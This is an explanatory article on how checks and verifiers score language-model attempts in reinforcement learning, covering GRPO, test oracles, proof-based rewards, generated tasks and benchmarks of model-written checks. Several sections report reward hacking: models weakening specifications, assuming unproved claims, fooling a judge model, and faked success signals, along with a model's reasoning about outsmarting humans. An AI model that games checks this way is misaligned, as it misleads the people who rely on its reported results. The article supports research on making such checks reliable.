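# Checks written by AI models for AI training tasks: when they are safe and when people should approve them

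## Tasks, checks and oracles in the training of AI models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn by predicting text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score can come from people or from a second model that imitates people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often produce the score alone, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the usual name for training on such scores, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its reward function gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise.

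DeepSeek-R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), is a prominent product of the method. Its precursor, R1-Zero, had no human-written reasoning to copy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), all of R1-Zero's rewards came from rules that checked format and accuracy, for example by matching answers or running code.

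A *task* is an instruction and the environment in which the model tries to carry it out, such as a request to fix a bug and the folder of code that contains it. A *check*, also called a verifier or grader in research papers, is the program or model that evaluates an attempt and returns pass or fail, which becomes the reward. Models now write many checks, and often the tasks too, but some training pipelines use a check only after a person has approved it. Which practice is sound for a given task depends on how the check can go wrong and what could reveal the error.

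### The training loop

One widely used version of the loop is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several separate attempts at a task, which form a group. The check gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training program then calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average. In the notation of *MDP-GRPO* (2026), attempt *i* gets the "advantage"

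$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally the program adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. Other terms in the formula keep each adjustment small, and the whole cycle repeats, typically hundreds of times, on fresh tasks.

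This arithmetic uses only the check's verdicts, whether or not they are right. The model learns only where those verdicts differ, because when all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out. So a check that fails every attempt wastes computing time but doesn't push the model in a bad direction, while a check that separates attempts by the wrong criterion trains the model to meet that criterion.

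*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also notes that the method only works for outputs that someone can verify objectively, and that even for these outputs the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

### A sorting function with three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of words and returns them from shortest to longest. The check runs the function on three lists and compares each result with a stored answer:

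- *pear, fig* should give *fig, pear*
- an empty list should give an empty list
- *plum, kiwi, fig* should give *fig, plum, kiwi*

The model makes four attempts and two pass, so the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the advantages are plus or minus one.

| Attempt | What the function does | Correct? | Verdict | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts by length; words of equal length keep their original order | Yes | Pass | +1 |
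| B | Deletes repeated words, then sorts as A does | No | Pass | +1 |
| C | Sorts by length; words of equal length go in alphabetical order | Yes | Fail | −1 |
| D | Returns the list unchanged | No | Fail | −1 |

Attempt B is a *false acceptance*, which means the check passes a wrong attempt. Given *fig, fig, pear*, the function loses a fig, but the check misses this fault because none of the three lists contains a repeated word. Attempt C is a *false rejection*, which means the check fails a correct attempt. The instruction allows *plum* and *kiwi* in either order, but C puts *kiwi* first and the stored answer puts *plum* first. Other papers, including *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), call these errors false positives and false negatives. The update favours B's deletion of repeated words as strongly as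 A's sound method, and discourages C as strongly as D, which did nothing.

Two changes would repair the check. One is to add a list with a repeated word. The other is to replace the stored answers with a test that the output contains the same words as the input, each the same number of times, and that no word is shorter than the one before it. This test is easy to program, but it is hard to notice that the task never specified an order for words of equal length.

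Two rates summarise errors of this kind. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct attempts that the check passes, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong attempts that it fails. In the example both are one half. Neither means much alone, since a check that fails everything has a perfect true negative rate. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, a benchmark of checks that models write, therefore work out both rates for each task, average each over all tasks, and combine them as

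$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 100$$

in percent. A check that always returns the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The sorting check scores 0 on its four attempts, no better than a coin. (Across the 19 models that Yin and colleagues compared, the true positive rate was always the lower of the two, and *Veritas* (2026) also found mostly false rejections on another benchmark.)

Both rates depend on the set of attempts as well as the check. Without B, the same three tests would have a true negative rate of 100% instead of 50%. Training changes the set of attempts. A model that earns reward by deleting repeated words will do it more often, so a rate measured on earlier attempts no longer applies.

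Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing what the task intended. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen language models, treats it as a special case of false acceptance. In reward hacking the model actively exploits an opening such as leaked information, whereas an ordinary false acceptance arises passively from a deficient test.

### The oracle problem

Only a reader who understood the instruction could fill in the "Correct?" column. Software testers have spent decades looking for ways to judge correctness without such a reader. They call any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that the survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces to William Howden in 1978. A computer can produce thousands of test inputs, but knowing the correct output for each can be as hard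 as writing a correct program. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) describes the extreme case, in which people write a program to find an answer they don't already have and so can't compare its output with a known answer.

Barr and colleagues define the ground truth, $G$, as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they concede that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. A practical oracle $D$ is *sound* if everything it accepts is truly acceptable, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and *complete* if it accepts everything acceptable, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. For a check, soundness means no false acceptances and completeness means no false rejections. In general an oracle cannot be both sound and complete, and in practice people use partial oracles.

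Their survey distinguishes the sources from which a tester can get a verdict:

- A *specified* oracle judges behaviour against a formal statement of what the program must do. The repaired sorting check is close to this. Most software has no such statement, and where one exists it may be too abstract to compare with actual output.
- A *derived* oracle comes from some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, or a second program that another team wrote independently. It can also come from a relation between several runs. For the exponential function, the results for *a* and −*a* must multiply to 1, so a tester can catch errors without knowing either value. The catch is that a program computing powers of 2 would satisfy the same relation.
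- An *implicit* oracle relies on general knowledge that certain events, crashes above all, are nearly always faults. It costs almost nothing and misses a great deal: all four sorting functions would run without crashing.
- A *human* oracle is the person who decides when none of the others exists. The cost falls both on writing the expected results and on judging the actual ones.

People are fallible oracles too. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people filtered the rules that a tool had inferred about Java programs and misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

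Software testers use the term "test oracle" broadly enough to include any check in a training loop, however bad. For training, it is more useful to reserve *oracle* for a source of correct verdicts that does not depend on the judgement of the model that wrote the check. A proof checker, an exact calculation or the result of running a program can serve as one. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank such signals in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do scientific research. They put formal verifiers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. The lowest band contains human judgement, weak signals and, last, a model's opinion. They argue that a machine's discovery deserves trust when a verifier outside the model decides what counts as a discovery. Their evidence is a collection of successes, such as theorem provers and a search that accepted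 only algebraically valid results, so it illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

Running a check as a program does not by itself make it independent of the model's judgement. If a model works out the three stored answers by reasoning and then writes a program that compares outputs with them, the verdict still depends on that reasoning. A check *tracks* an oracle if it returns the same verdict as the oracle on the attempts that training will produce, including those the model makes after it has learned from the check.

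Researchers disagree about how hard it is to write such a check. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *ReSyn*, start from the familiar observation that many problems are easier to verify than to solve. Completing a Sudoku, for example, is harder than confirming that a filled grid is correct. Yin and colleagues note that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a check has to accept every valid solution and reject everything else. For coding agents, the Qwen Team goes further and argues that plausible solutions are now easy to produce and reliable verification is becoming the harder problem.

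These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Checking is easy when someone can define success briefly and completely, as the rules of Sudoku do in a few lines. But a request to repair software often leaves out what its author took for granted, and the Qwen Team mentions instructions that refer to private discussions the model cannot access.

### Who writes the check and who accepts it

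Training pipelines differ on both points, and three arrangements matter for the comparison.

A model can write the task and its check together. In *ReSyn*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, received about 100 topic keywords and wrote eight small programs for each, every one containing a problem generator, a question template and a check. In one example, the problem is to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, and the check computes that total itself and compares it with the answer. The same model then reviewed the code and the questions, revised those it found faulty, and discarded any that failed again. A further filter removed programs whose difficulty setting had no reliable effect on how often the model solved the problems. The remaining 418 programs supplied 16,000 training problems for a smaller model. No person approves the checks at any step. A model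 may also write the tasks and checks for its own training.

A model can instead write the check for a task that already exists. In the study by Yin and colleagues, an AI agent gets the same instruction and environment as a solver and has to write a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt. The Qwen Team's coding pipeline starts with real changes from GitHub, the public code-hosting site, and separates each into the repair and the tests that came with it. An automated process turns the tests into a checking script, which must fail on the code before the repair and pass on the code after it. An agent reworks scripts that do not meet this requirement. The repair and tests come from the repository's history, so no model invented them for the task, but the team says that meeting the requirement does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction.

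Under *human approval*, a person must examine and accept each check before it enters training, whether a model or a person wrote it. A developer can add this requirement as the last step before training, either in one of the two automated pipelines or for checks that colleagues wrote by hand.

Cost is the main reason to leave that step out. Automatic rewards became attractive because they replace costly human labelling, as Cai and colleagues note, and hand-built checks bring back part of that cost. Earlier collections of training puzzles stayed small and repetitive because people had to design each kind, according to He and colleagues. The incentive to skip the step grows when models build their own training data. Yin and colleagues describe loops in which agents jointly generate tasks and reward functions for their own later learning. Every new task in such a loop needs a check, and a wrong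 check can repeatedly reward the same violation or discard the same valid solution.

The burden of expert review depends on how many tasks share a check, so the Qwen Team's unqualified claim that such review cannot scale is too hasty. Assuming ten minutes per check, one person could read all 418 *ReSyn* programs, which cover all 16,000 problems, in about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks. Reviewing a hundred thousand repository tasks, each with its own script, would take one person about eight years.

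## Choosing what makes a verdict correct when a model writes both task and check

When a model writes both a task and its check, the two can agree and both be wrong. Something outside the model has to ensure that passing the check means the task was done correctly. Developers have used the output of a running program, a formal proof, a slow but simple solution, and agreement between the parts of a task, though some have relied only on the model's own judgment.

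An exact oracle makes the verdict correct for the task as written, but it does not show that the task matches what anyone intended or that training on it improves a model. If the sorting task's author had mistakenly asked for the longest words first, training with an exact check would have taught the model to repeat that mistake.

| Source of the verdict | What the model writes | What a computer works out independently | What can still be wrong |
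|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program | A program and an input | The output | Whether the exercise is useful |
| Program verifier | Code and its proof | Whether the proof holds for every input | The specification |
| Generated environment | Problem generator, question and check | The answer that the check's code produces | Whether the code matches the question |
| Slow solution | A simple solution and test inputs | The expected outputs | The model's reading of the problem, and inputs it never tried |
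| Code-as-task | Instruction, check, example solution, failure cases | Whether these parts agree | Errors they share, and missing information |
| Vote or self-judgement | Answers and opinions | At most a count of votes | Anything the model gets wrong consistently |

### Running a program

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on exercises that it invented itself, with no questions or answers from people. Each exercise starts from a triplet: a short Python program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The model writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output. The exercises come in three types, depending on which item the model has to supply:

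- In *deduction*, the model gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output.
- In *induction*, it gets some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program.

Suppose the program counts the different letters in a word, so that *banana* gives 3. In the abduction exercise, *cat* is as good an answer as *banana*. The check accepts it because it runs the program on the proposed input and compares the outputs. Comparing the proposed input with the stored one would have wrongly rejected *cat*. For induction, the check runs the new program on every input-output pair. Half of the pairs stay hidden until then, so a program that only memorises the examples fails.

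An exercise enters the pool only if its program runs without an error, returns something, uses none of the listed packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output twice. Comparing two runs is a simple but imperfect substitute for proving that the program is deterministic. On its own, this comparison would let through half of all programs that choose between two values by a coin toss.

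The weakest part is the description in the induction exercises. Many programs fit any small set of input-output pairs, so the description must indicate which one is intended, but Zhao and colleagues place no constraint on it. If the description is misleading, Python still computes every output correctly, but the check fails a program that follows the description.

The model also earns a reward for proposing exercises. It attempts each one several times, and if $\bar r$ is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

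$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Exercises that the solver always or never solves earn nothing, since they give it little to learn from. Among the rest, the formula favours the hardest exercises, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. An exercise solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved in four of eight earns only 0.5. Because the formula uses difficulty as a proxy for usefulness, a pointlessly convoluted calculation can earn as much as an exercise that teaches a common programming technique.

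Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code, Absolute Zero raised the average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best model trained on curated data from the same start reached 44.3. The best earlier model in the comparison reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems, but it started from the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for training on curated mathematics problems. So at this size, self-made exercises are roughly as good as curated ones, and which does better depends on the starting model.

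Zhao and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the method. The average fell from 46.8 to 43.3 without abduction and induction, and to 45.4 when the model no longer learned to propose better exercises. Python computed the verdicts in every version, so the losses came from the choice of exercises rather than from incorrect verdicts.

The version trained from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced disturbing reasoning. It once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such a system still needs oversight, even if nobody has to curate its tasks. A few examples cannot show whether the training caused this reasoning or the starting model was already prone to it. An oracle for answers does not guard against such reasoning, because the check compares only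 the final answer and rewards a correct one regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

### Proving a program correct

A program verifier can establish what a program does on every input, while running the program shows what it does on only one. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification next to the code, stating what the code may assume and what it must deliver. The verifier turns the code and specification into logical statements, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. The solver usually needs hints, such as a loop invariant, which is a statement that remains true on every pass through a loop.

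Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, turned such a verifier into a training reward. In one of their examples the program has to search a list for a value and return its position. The specification has three clauses:

- The result lies between 0 and the length of the list.
- If the result is less than the length, the value is at that position.
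- The value is at no earlier position.

A result equal to the length therefore means that the value is absent. If someone deletes the third clause, a program that always returns the length satisfies the other two without searching. The verifier would correctly certify this program, because the program meets the remaining specification.

For this reason the model receives a fixed specification and writes only the code and the proof. The design is strong partly because the model does not define success. The model could still cheat by returning a weaker specification, or by telling the verifier to assume what the proof should establish. An integrity audit checks for both by requiring the specification in the submitted program to match the original exactly, and by searching for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without proof.

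The audit outranks the verifier. A submission's score is

$$s = \Omega - a - 3b + 2v$$

where $\Omega$, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of proof obligations that the submission meets. The term $a$ is 1 if the specification has changed, $b$ is 1 if the proof contains a forbidden assumption, and $v$ is 1 if the whole program verifies and passes the audit. All three are otherwise 0. The environment fixes the list of obligations in advance, so the model cannot raise $\Omega$ by adding trivial ones. The weights produce this order:

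| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, honest proof | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only because the specification has changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

With partial credit, the share of tasks in which the model produced verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. A pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%, so most of the improvement came from partial credit. A pass-or-fail verdict from the same verifier is just as correct, but the model learns nothing from it when every attempt at a hard proof fails.

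Ma and colleagues also used SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from real faults in Python projects and include a formal model of the behaviour that a repair should produce. Training raised the share of verified solutions on held-out tasks from 56.3% to 100%. When the agent also had to repair the project itself, 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's own tests, up from 59.6%. The gap between 100% and 72.5% is only a rough indication because the rates come from different versions of the task, but the obvious explanation is that the proof covers only the formal model, which leaves out much of the project.

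Letting the model write the specification too would bring back the problem of the missing third clause. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that wrote both the code and the specification produced weakened specifications.

### Programs that set questions and mark the answers

In *ReSyn*, where a model wrote 418 small programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, no specification comes from outside. Its grid puzzle asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, for example through this small grid:

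| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |

The check calculates the lowest cost of reaching each cell from the costs of the cells above it and to its left, and here it would get 19. The model that wrote the puzzle never had to do this arithmetic, and one program can mark any number of grids. But the verdict is right only if the code correctly translates the English question, and the same model wrote both. Small mismatches are easy to make. For example, the check as printed accepts only digits between the answer tags, so it fails a correct number with a space beside it.

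He and colleagues used two kinds of filter. First, a reviewing model kept a program only if its check worked without a stored answer, or if its puzzle was easy for a computer and hard by hand. The model also read the questions for missing information and loopholes. Second, they had a model attempt puzzles at five levels of difficulty and kept only programs on which its success rate fell significantly as the level rose. This removes trivial and impossible puzzles, but it can miss a wrong check. For example, a grid check that always stepped to the neighbouring cell with the lower value would often find the true minimum on small grids but rarely on large ones. It would therefore reject correct answers more often as the grids grew, and the program would pass the difficulty test.

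Training on the puzzles raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 65.9 to 75.2 on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 82.3 to 91.4 on school mathematics problems. Training with the coded checks improved the Big-Bench Hard score by 14% in relative terms, compared with 4% for training on answers that the model had written without code or a check. This is good evidence for computing answers instead of trusting a model to state them, but it doesn't show how many of the 418 checks were right.

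Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had people examine checks written by a language model. An AI coding agent first rebuilt 149 real websites from screenshots, each with its own database and a way for programs to query it. Each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. A language model then wrote about 50 tasks per site, each with a validation program. One task is to find the name and price of the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. Its validation program runs the same search directly on the database and uses the result as the expected answer.

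Four graduate students, working in pairs, rated two sets of 15 examples. They found that an agent could carry out 90% of the tasks as described, but that only 76% of the checks judged success correctly. With so few examples, the true figure for the checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The most common fault was that resetting a website filled its database with different random data, so the expected answer no longer matched what the agent found. Running the validation program again fixes this.

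A deterministic check with the wrong expected answer gives the same wrong verdict every time. Determinism and explicit rules therefore don't make the checks a reliable foundation, although Chae and colleagues argue that they do. Determinism does let people reproduce, trace and fix a fault, which is much harder when a judge model's verdicts vary. Fine-tuning on the attempts that passed raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from 7.88% to 13.94% on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of tasks on other websites. Training can evidently benefit from checks with substantial faults, though checks with fewer faults might have helped more.

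### A slow solution as the reference

Programming contest problems have to be solved quickly on very large inputs. Finding a fast method is hard, but a slow one is often obvious and gives the same answers on small inputs. A model can therefore write a reliable reference solution for small inputs even when it can't find a method fast enough for the large ones.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) mainly computed expected outputs with solutions that human contestants had written, and required two of these to agree on more than 90% of the test inputs. It also proposes a method for invented problems, which have no such solutions. A model writes a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility, and a program that recognises valid inputs. It then writes generators for ten small but awkward inputs, and the brute-force solution supplies the expected outputs. An eleventh input has the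 maximum permitted size and serves only to catch slow programs.

One contest problem shows why this works. It gives two rows of cards, each card showing a letter or a blank symbol, and asks whether the rows can be made identical by rearranging the cards and replacing each blank with one of seven letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to solve the problem directly. The brute-force program it wrote tried all seven letters for every blank. This method soon becomes too slow as the rows grow, but the program finished for rows of up to about ten cards, and all its outputs were correct.

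The comparison was with AceCoder, a method in which a model writes complete test cases, outputs included, and discards those that a stronger model's solution fails. Both methods judged 50 sample solutions to each of 165 contest problems:

| Method | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | 32.49% | 2.59% |
| Brute-force reference | 17.67% | 2.19% |

The brute-force reference probably accounts for less of this than it seems to. A wrong expected output mainly causes false rejections, which were rare under both methods. The large difference is in false acceptances, which depend more on whether the test inputs expose a fault. Even an oracle that gives the right output for any input leaves someone to choose the inputs. Another experiment by He and colleagues also suggests that this choice matters. It took the outputs from human-written solutions and compared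 inputs that a model had written directly with a fuller set that added inputs from generator programs, some of them designed to break plausible wrong solutions. With the fuller set, the share of one small model's accepted programs that were actually correct rose from 42% to 79%.

Even the improved method accepts more than one in six wrong solutions. One gap in the design is that the maximum-size input tests only whether a program finishes in time, so a program still passes if its numbers overflow on large inputs and it prints nonsense. Another is that the same model reads the problem statement for both the solution and the inputs, so if it misunderstands the statement, the expected outputs will be consistent but wrong.

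### Tasks that come with their own tests

Requests to a customer-service agent have no brute-force solution. For such requests, *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) uses a format called Code-as-Task. A model explores an environment, such as an online shop with a database of orders and tools for changing them. Then it writes an instruction, a check, an example solution and three failure cases, which are attempts that the check should reject. Everything except the instruction is code. The computer runs this code and keeps the task only if the check accepts the example solution and rejects all three failure cases.

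The filter rejects most tasks when a weak model writes them. With Llama-3.1-8B, 47.7% of tasks passed when the only requirement was that the check run. Adding the example solution cut this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases cut it to 5.2%.

One of the researchers then read 50 attempts for each version of the filter. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased false acceptances through a selection effect. Suppose that 5 checks in 100 accept anything, including an agent that does nothing. All 5 pass any example solution. If only 10 of the other 95 tasks have an example solution that works, the 5 bad checks make up a third of the survivors. The failure cases are meant to remove these checks, and with them the researcher found no false acceptances among the 50 attempts. That is encouraging, but a sample of this size could easily miss a rate of a few percent, and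 all the attempts came from a model that had not yet learned from the checks.

The same model then attempted 800 of its own tasks and trained on the attempts that passed. Its average success rate on existing tests in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model also judged its own attempts, reached 12.9%. Success in web browsing rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, but in airline bookings it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

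Zhou and colleagues also tried both methods with a larger model supplying the attempts, and trained on every attempt regardless of the verdict. The difference between the methods shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. The methods also generate tasks differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, but it fits the idea that a better check matters most when its verdict decides what the model learns.

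The computer establishes only consistency here. If the model wrongly treats opened items as refundable at the shop, the instruction, check, solution and failure cases can all contain that error and still agree perfectly.

### The model's own agreement or judgement

Some methods have no outside source of correct answers. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, the most frequent answer provisionally counts as correct, and attempts that match it earn the reward. People may still supply the questions.

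Rewarding a model's most common answer can produce mostly correct rewards at first, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, and in ten attempts the model answers 12 three times and gives seven other wrong answers once each. The three attempts that answer 12 are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly earn nothing, so 70% of the rewards are correct. Training then makes 12 more frequent. When eight of the ten attempts answer 12, only 20% of the rewards are correct. When all ten do, every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model away from its error.

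In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap. They trained a small Qwen model by majority voting on mathematics problems and compared the rewards with the known answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80% as the answers became less varied. The share of questions with a correct majority answer stayed near 70%.

Their remedy uses the same model as a verifier too. It examines the reasoning behind the majority answer and drops the question unless most of its judgements are favourable. The model learns to verify by training on the vote's results, with the majority answer as an example of a correct solution and the rarest answer as an example of an incorrect one. The hope is that this teaches it to recognise sound reasoning where the vote is right, so that it can spot unsound reasoning where the vote is wrong. In the experiment, more than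 90% of the rewards stayed correct, and the share of kept questions with a correct majority answer rose from 75% to 88%. Average accuracy across four benchmarks, including corrections the model made after checking its work, was 5.7 points higher than with voting alone.

So a model can extract more from its own answers than a vote does. It still cannot catch an error that it makes consistently and also judges to be correct, and about one provisional answer in eight remained wrong. The researchers detected the problem only because they had known answers to compare against. Without them, they would have seen only that the model's answers were becoming more consistent.

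*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with a judge. The task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. A fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged the answers of another copy during training. An exact program also recorded whether each answer was correct, but its results did not affect the reward.

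The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under each prompt. Later, the model being trained found answers that fooled the judge under three of the prompts, and its rewards rose while its real performance suffered. The model did not fool the judge under the fourth prompt, which was the most explicit, and it improved by about 20%, as much as it did when the exact program gave the rewards.

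A careful prompt does not guarantee that a judge is safe. All four prompts looked good on the early attempts, and it took an exact program to find out which of them stayed reliable during training. A developer who has such a program can use it as the check and does not need the judge.

Simonds and colleagues had more success with integration problems. On a simple set, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of answers and wrongly rejected about another 10%. The model still improved, although false acceptances slowly became more common. When the model also wrote its own practice problems, its score on questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8% to 43%. Self-judgement can therefore help for a while. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether more capable models will get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at detecting it.

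### A right verdict on the wrong task

Zhou and colleagues found that many instructions were still incomplete after passing all their filters. In a typical example, the instruction was "Help me return one of my latest orders", but the check accepted only one particular order. An agent that returns a different recent order follows the instruction but fails the check.

The tests cannot catch this, because the same model wrote the instruction and the example solution. Its solution returns the order it intended and passes, while the failure cases do something else and fail. The code runs correctly, and the database records which order the agent returned. A better oracle would not help, because the information is missing from the instruction.

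This is why the most exact oracles cover rather narrow tasks. When the task is to work out what a program returns, the program defines the task completely, leaving no room for a different intention. A request to a shop depends on what the customer wants, which the instruction may express badly. Freezing a specification, as Ma and colleagues do, keeps the model from changing the definition, but somebody still has to make sure the specification is right.

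A task that a model invented may have no customer and no original intention behind it. The sensible standard is then whether practice on it improves performance on tasks that people do care about. Zhao, Zhou, Chae and their colleagues all apply this standard when they test their trained models on established benchmarks. But a benchmark score measures the effect of all the training tasks combined. A model can improve because most of the tasks are good, while a minority with incomplete instructions or faulty checks teaches it something nobody wanted, and the score can't be used to identify that minority.

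## Having a model write the check for a given task

Some researchers test a model's checks directly to find out how often they are wrong. Yin and colleagues and *Veritas* both took tasks that already had a check, withheld it, and had a model write a new one from the instruction and the environment. They then ran both checks on the same attempts and compared the verdicts.

Writing a check is usually harder than solving the task, because the check has to accept every valid solution. For each detail of an attempt, the author has to decide whether the task requires it or whether another valid attempt could do it differently.

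*Veritas* also describes practical obstacles. The model writing the check explores a working environment, but the check will have access only to what an attempt leaves behind, which may be a set of files with no record of how they got there. Some requirements appear nowhere in the instruction. For example, a refund request may not mention that company policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation first. Programmers normally find their mistakes by running tests, but the model can't test the check on the attempts it will judge, because they don't exist yet.

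The same difficulty appears in formal verification, where the specification serves as the check. *VeriBench* tests coding agents on verified programs in Lean 4, a language for writing machine-checked proofs. Three leading agents stated theorems about their programs, and a judge model estimated that these covered at most 11% of the reference. The estimate is rough, since the judge's ratings correlated at only 0.70 with human ratings. Still, it suggests that stating what a program should do may limit agents as much as proving that the program does it.

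### What 19 models produced

Yin and colleagues collected 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95, the check examines the functions an agent called, for example to cancel restaurant bookings, and the arguments it used. In 80, it examines the agent's interactions or the state they leave behind, such as the contents of a shop's database. In the other 47, the agent has to repair real Python projects.

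Each check-writing agent had up to 90 minutes per task and could try its draft on attempts it made up. The researchers then froze the check and ran it on hidden attempts, 4,993 across all tasks. The 1,566 correct attempts are a reference solution for each task and variants that change the formatting or reach the same result another way. The 3,427 wrong attempts include unfinished work, near misses and 798 attacks, which fake a sign of success or exploit a gap in the checking. An audit of the original checks had already removed 45 tasks with confirmed faults.

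All 19 models ran in the same harness, the program that gives a model its tools and calls it repeatedly until the work is done. The last column is the score defined earlier, the sum of the two rates minus 100.

| Model | Valid attempts accepted | Wrong attempts rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
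| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Checks written by the 19 models rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid attempts (the true negative rate) but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones (the true positive rate), so even the best model's checks failed almost a third of the valid attempts.

The averages conceal a large difference between kinds of task:

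| Kind of task | Valid attempts accepted | Wrong attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% |

A program can often compare a function call directly with the instruction. For a state task, whoever writes the check has to work out what the database should contain afterwards, and the check may have to replay the attempt to find out what it actually contains. The extra room for mistakes is a plausible reason for the gap. On function calls, eight of the models accepted valid attempts more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, so these models aren't too strict on every kind of task.

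The harness mattered about as much as the choice among the leading models. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the best result in the study, when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The reasoning settings also differed between harnesses, and each model wrote its checks only once per harness, so differences smaller than these may mean little.

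### Checks that reject everything

Most false rejections come from checks that fail every attempt at their task, right or wrong. In Yin and colleagues' detailed records, which cover nine of the models, such checks caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

A separate batch of checks by GPT-6-astra makes the pattern clearer. In one run, 123 of its 222 checks accepted every valid attempt, 76 accepted none, and only 23 fell in between. Of the 76, all but one also rejected every wrong attempt. (The exception rejected every correct attempt and accepted a wrong one.)

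Each of these 75 checks has a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%, so together they lower the first average and raise the second. The full run accepted 64.0% of valid attempts and rejected 95.0% of wrong ones. Without the 75, this works out to about 97% and 92% for the other 147, and the other runs in the batch give similar results. For this model, about a third of the generated checks are useless, and the rest are fairly accurate but err more often by accepting wrong work, so it is slightly misleading to call generated checks too strict.

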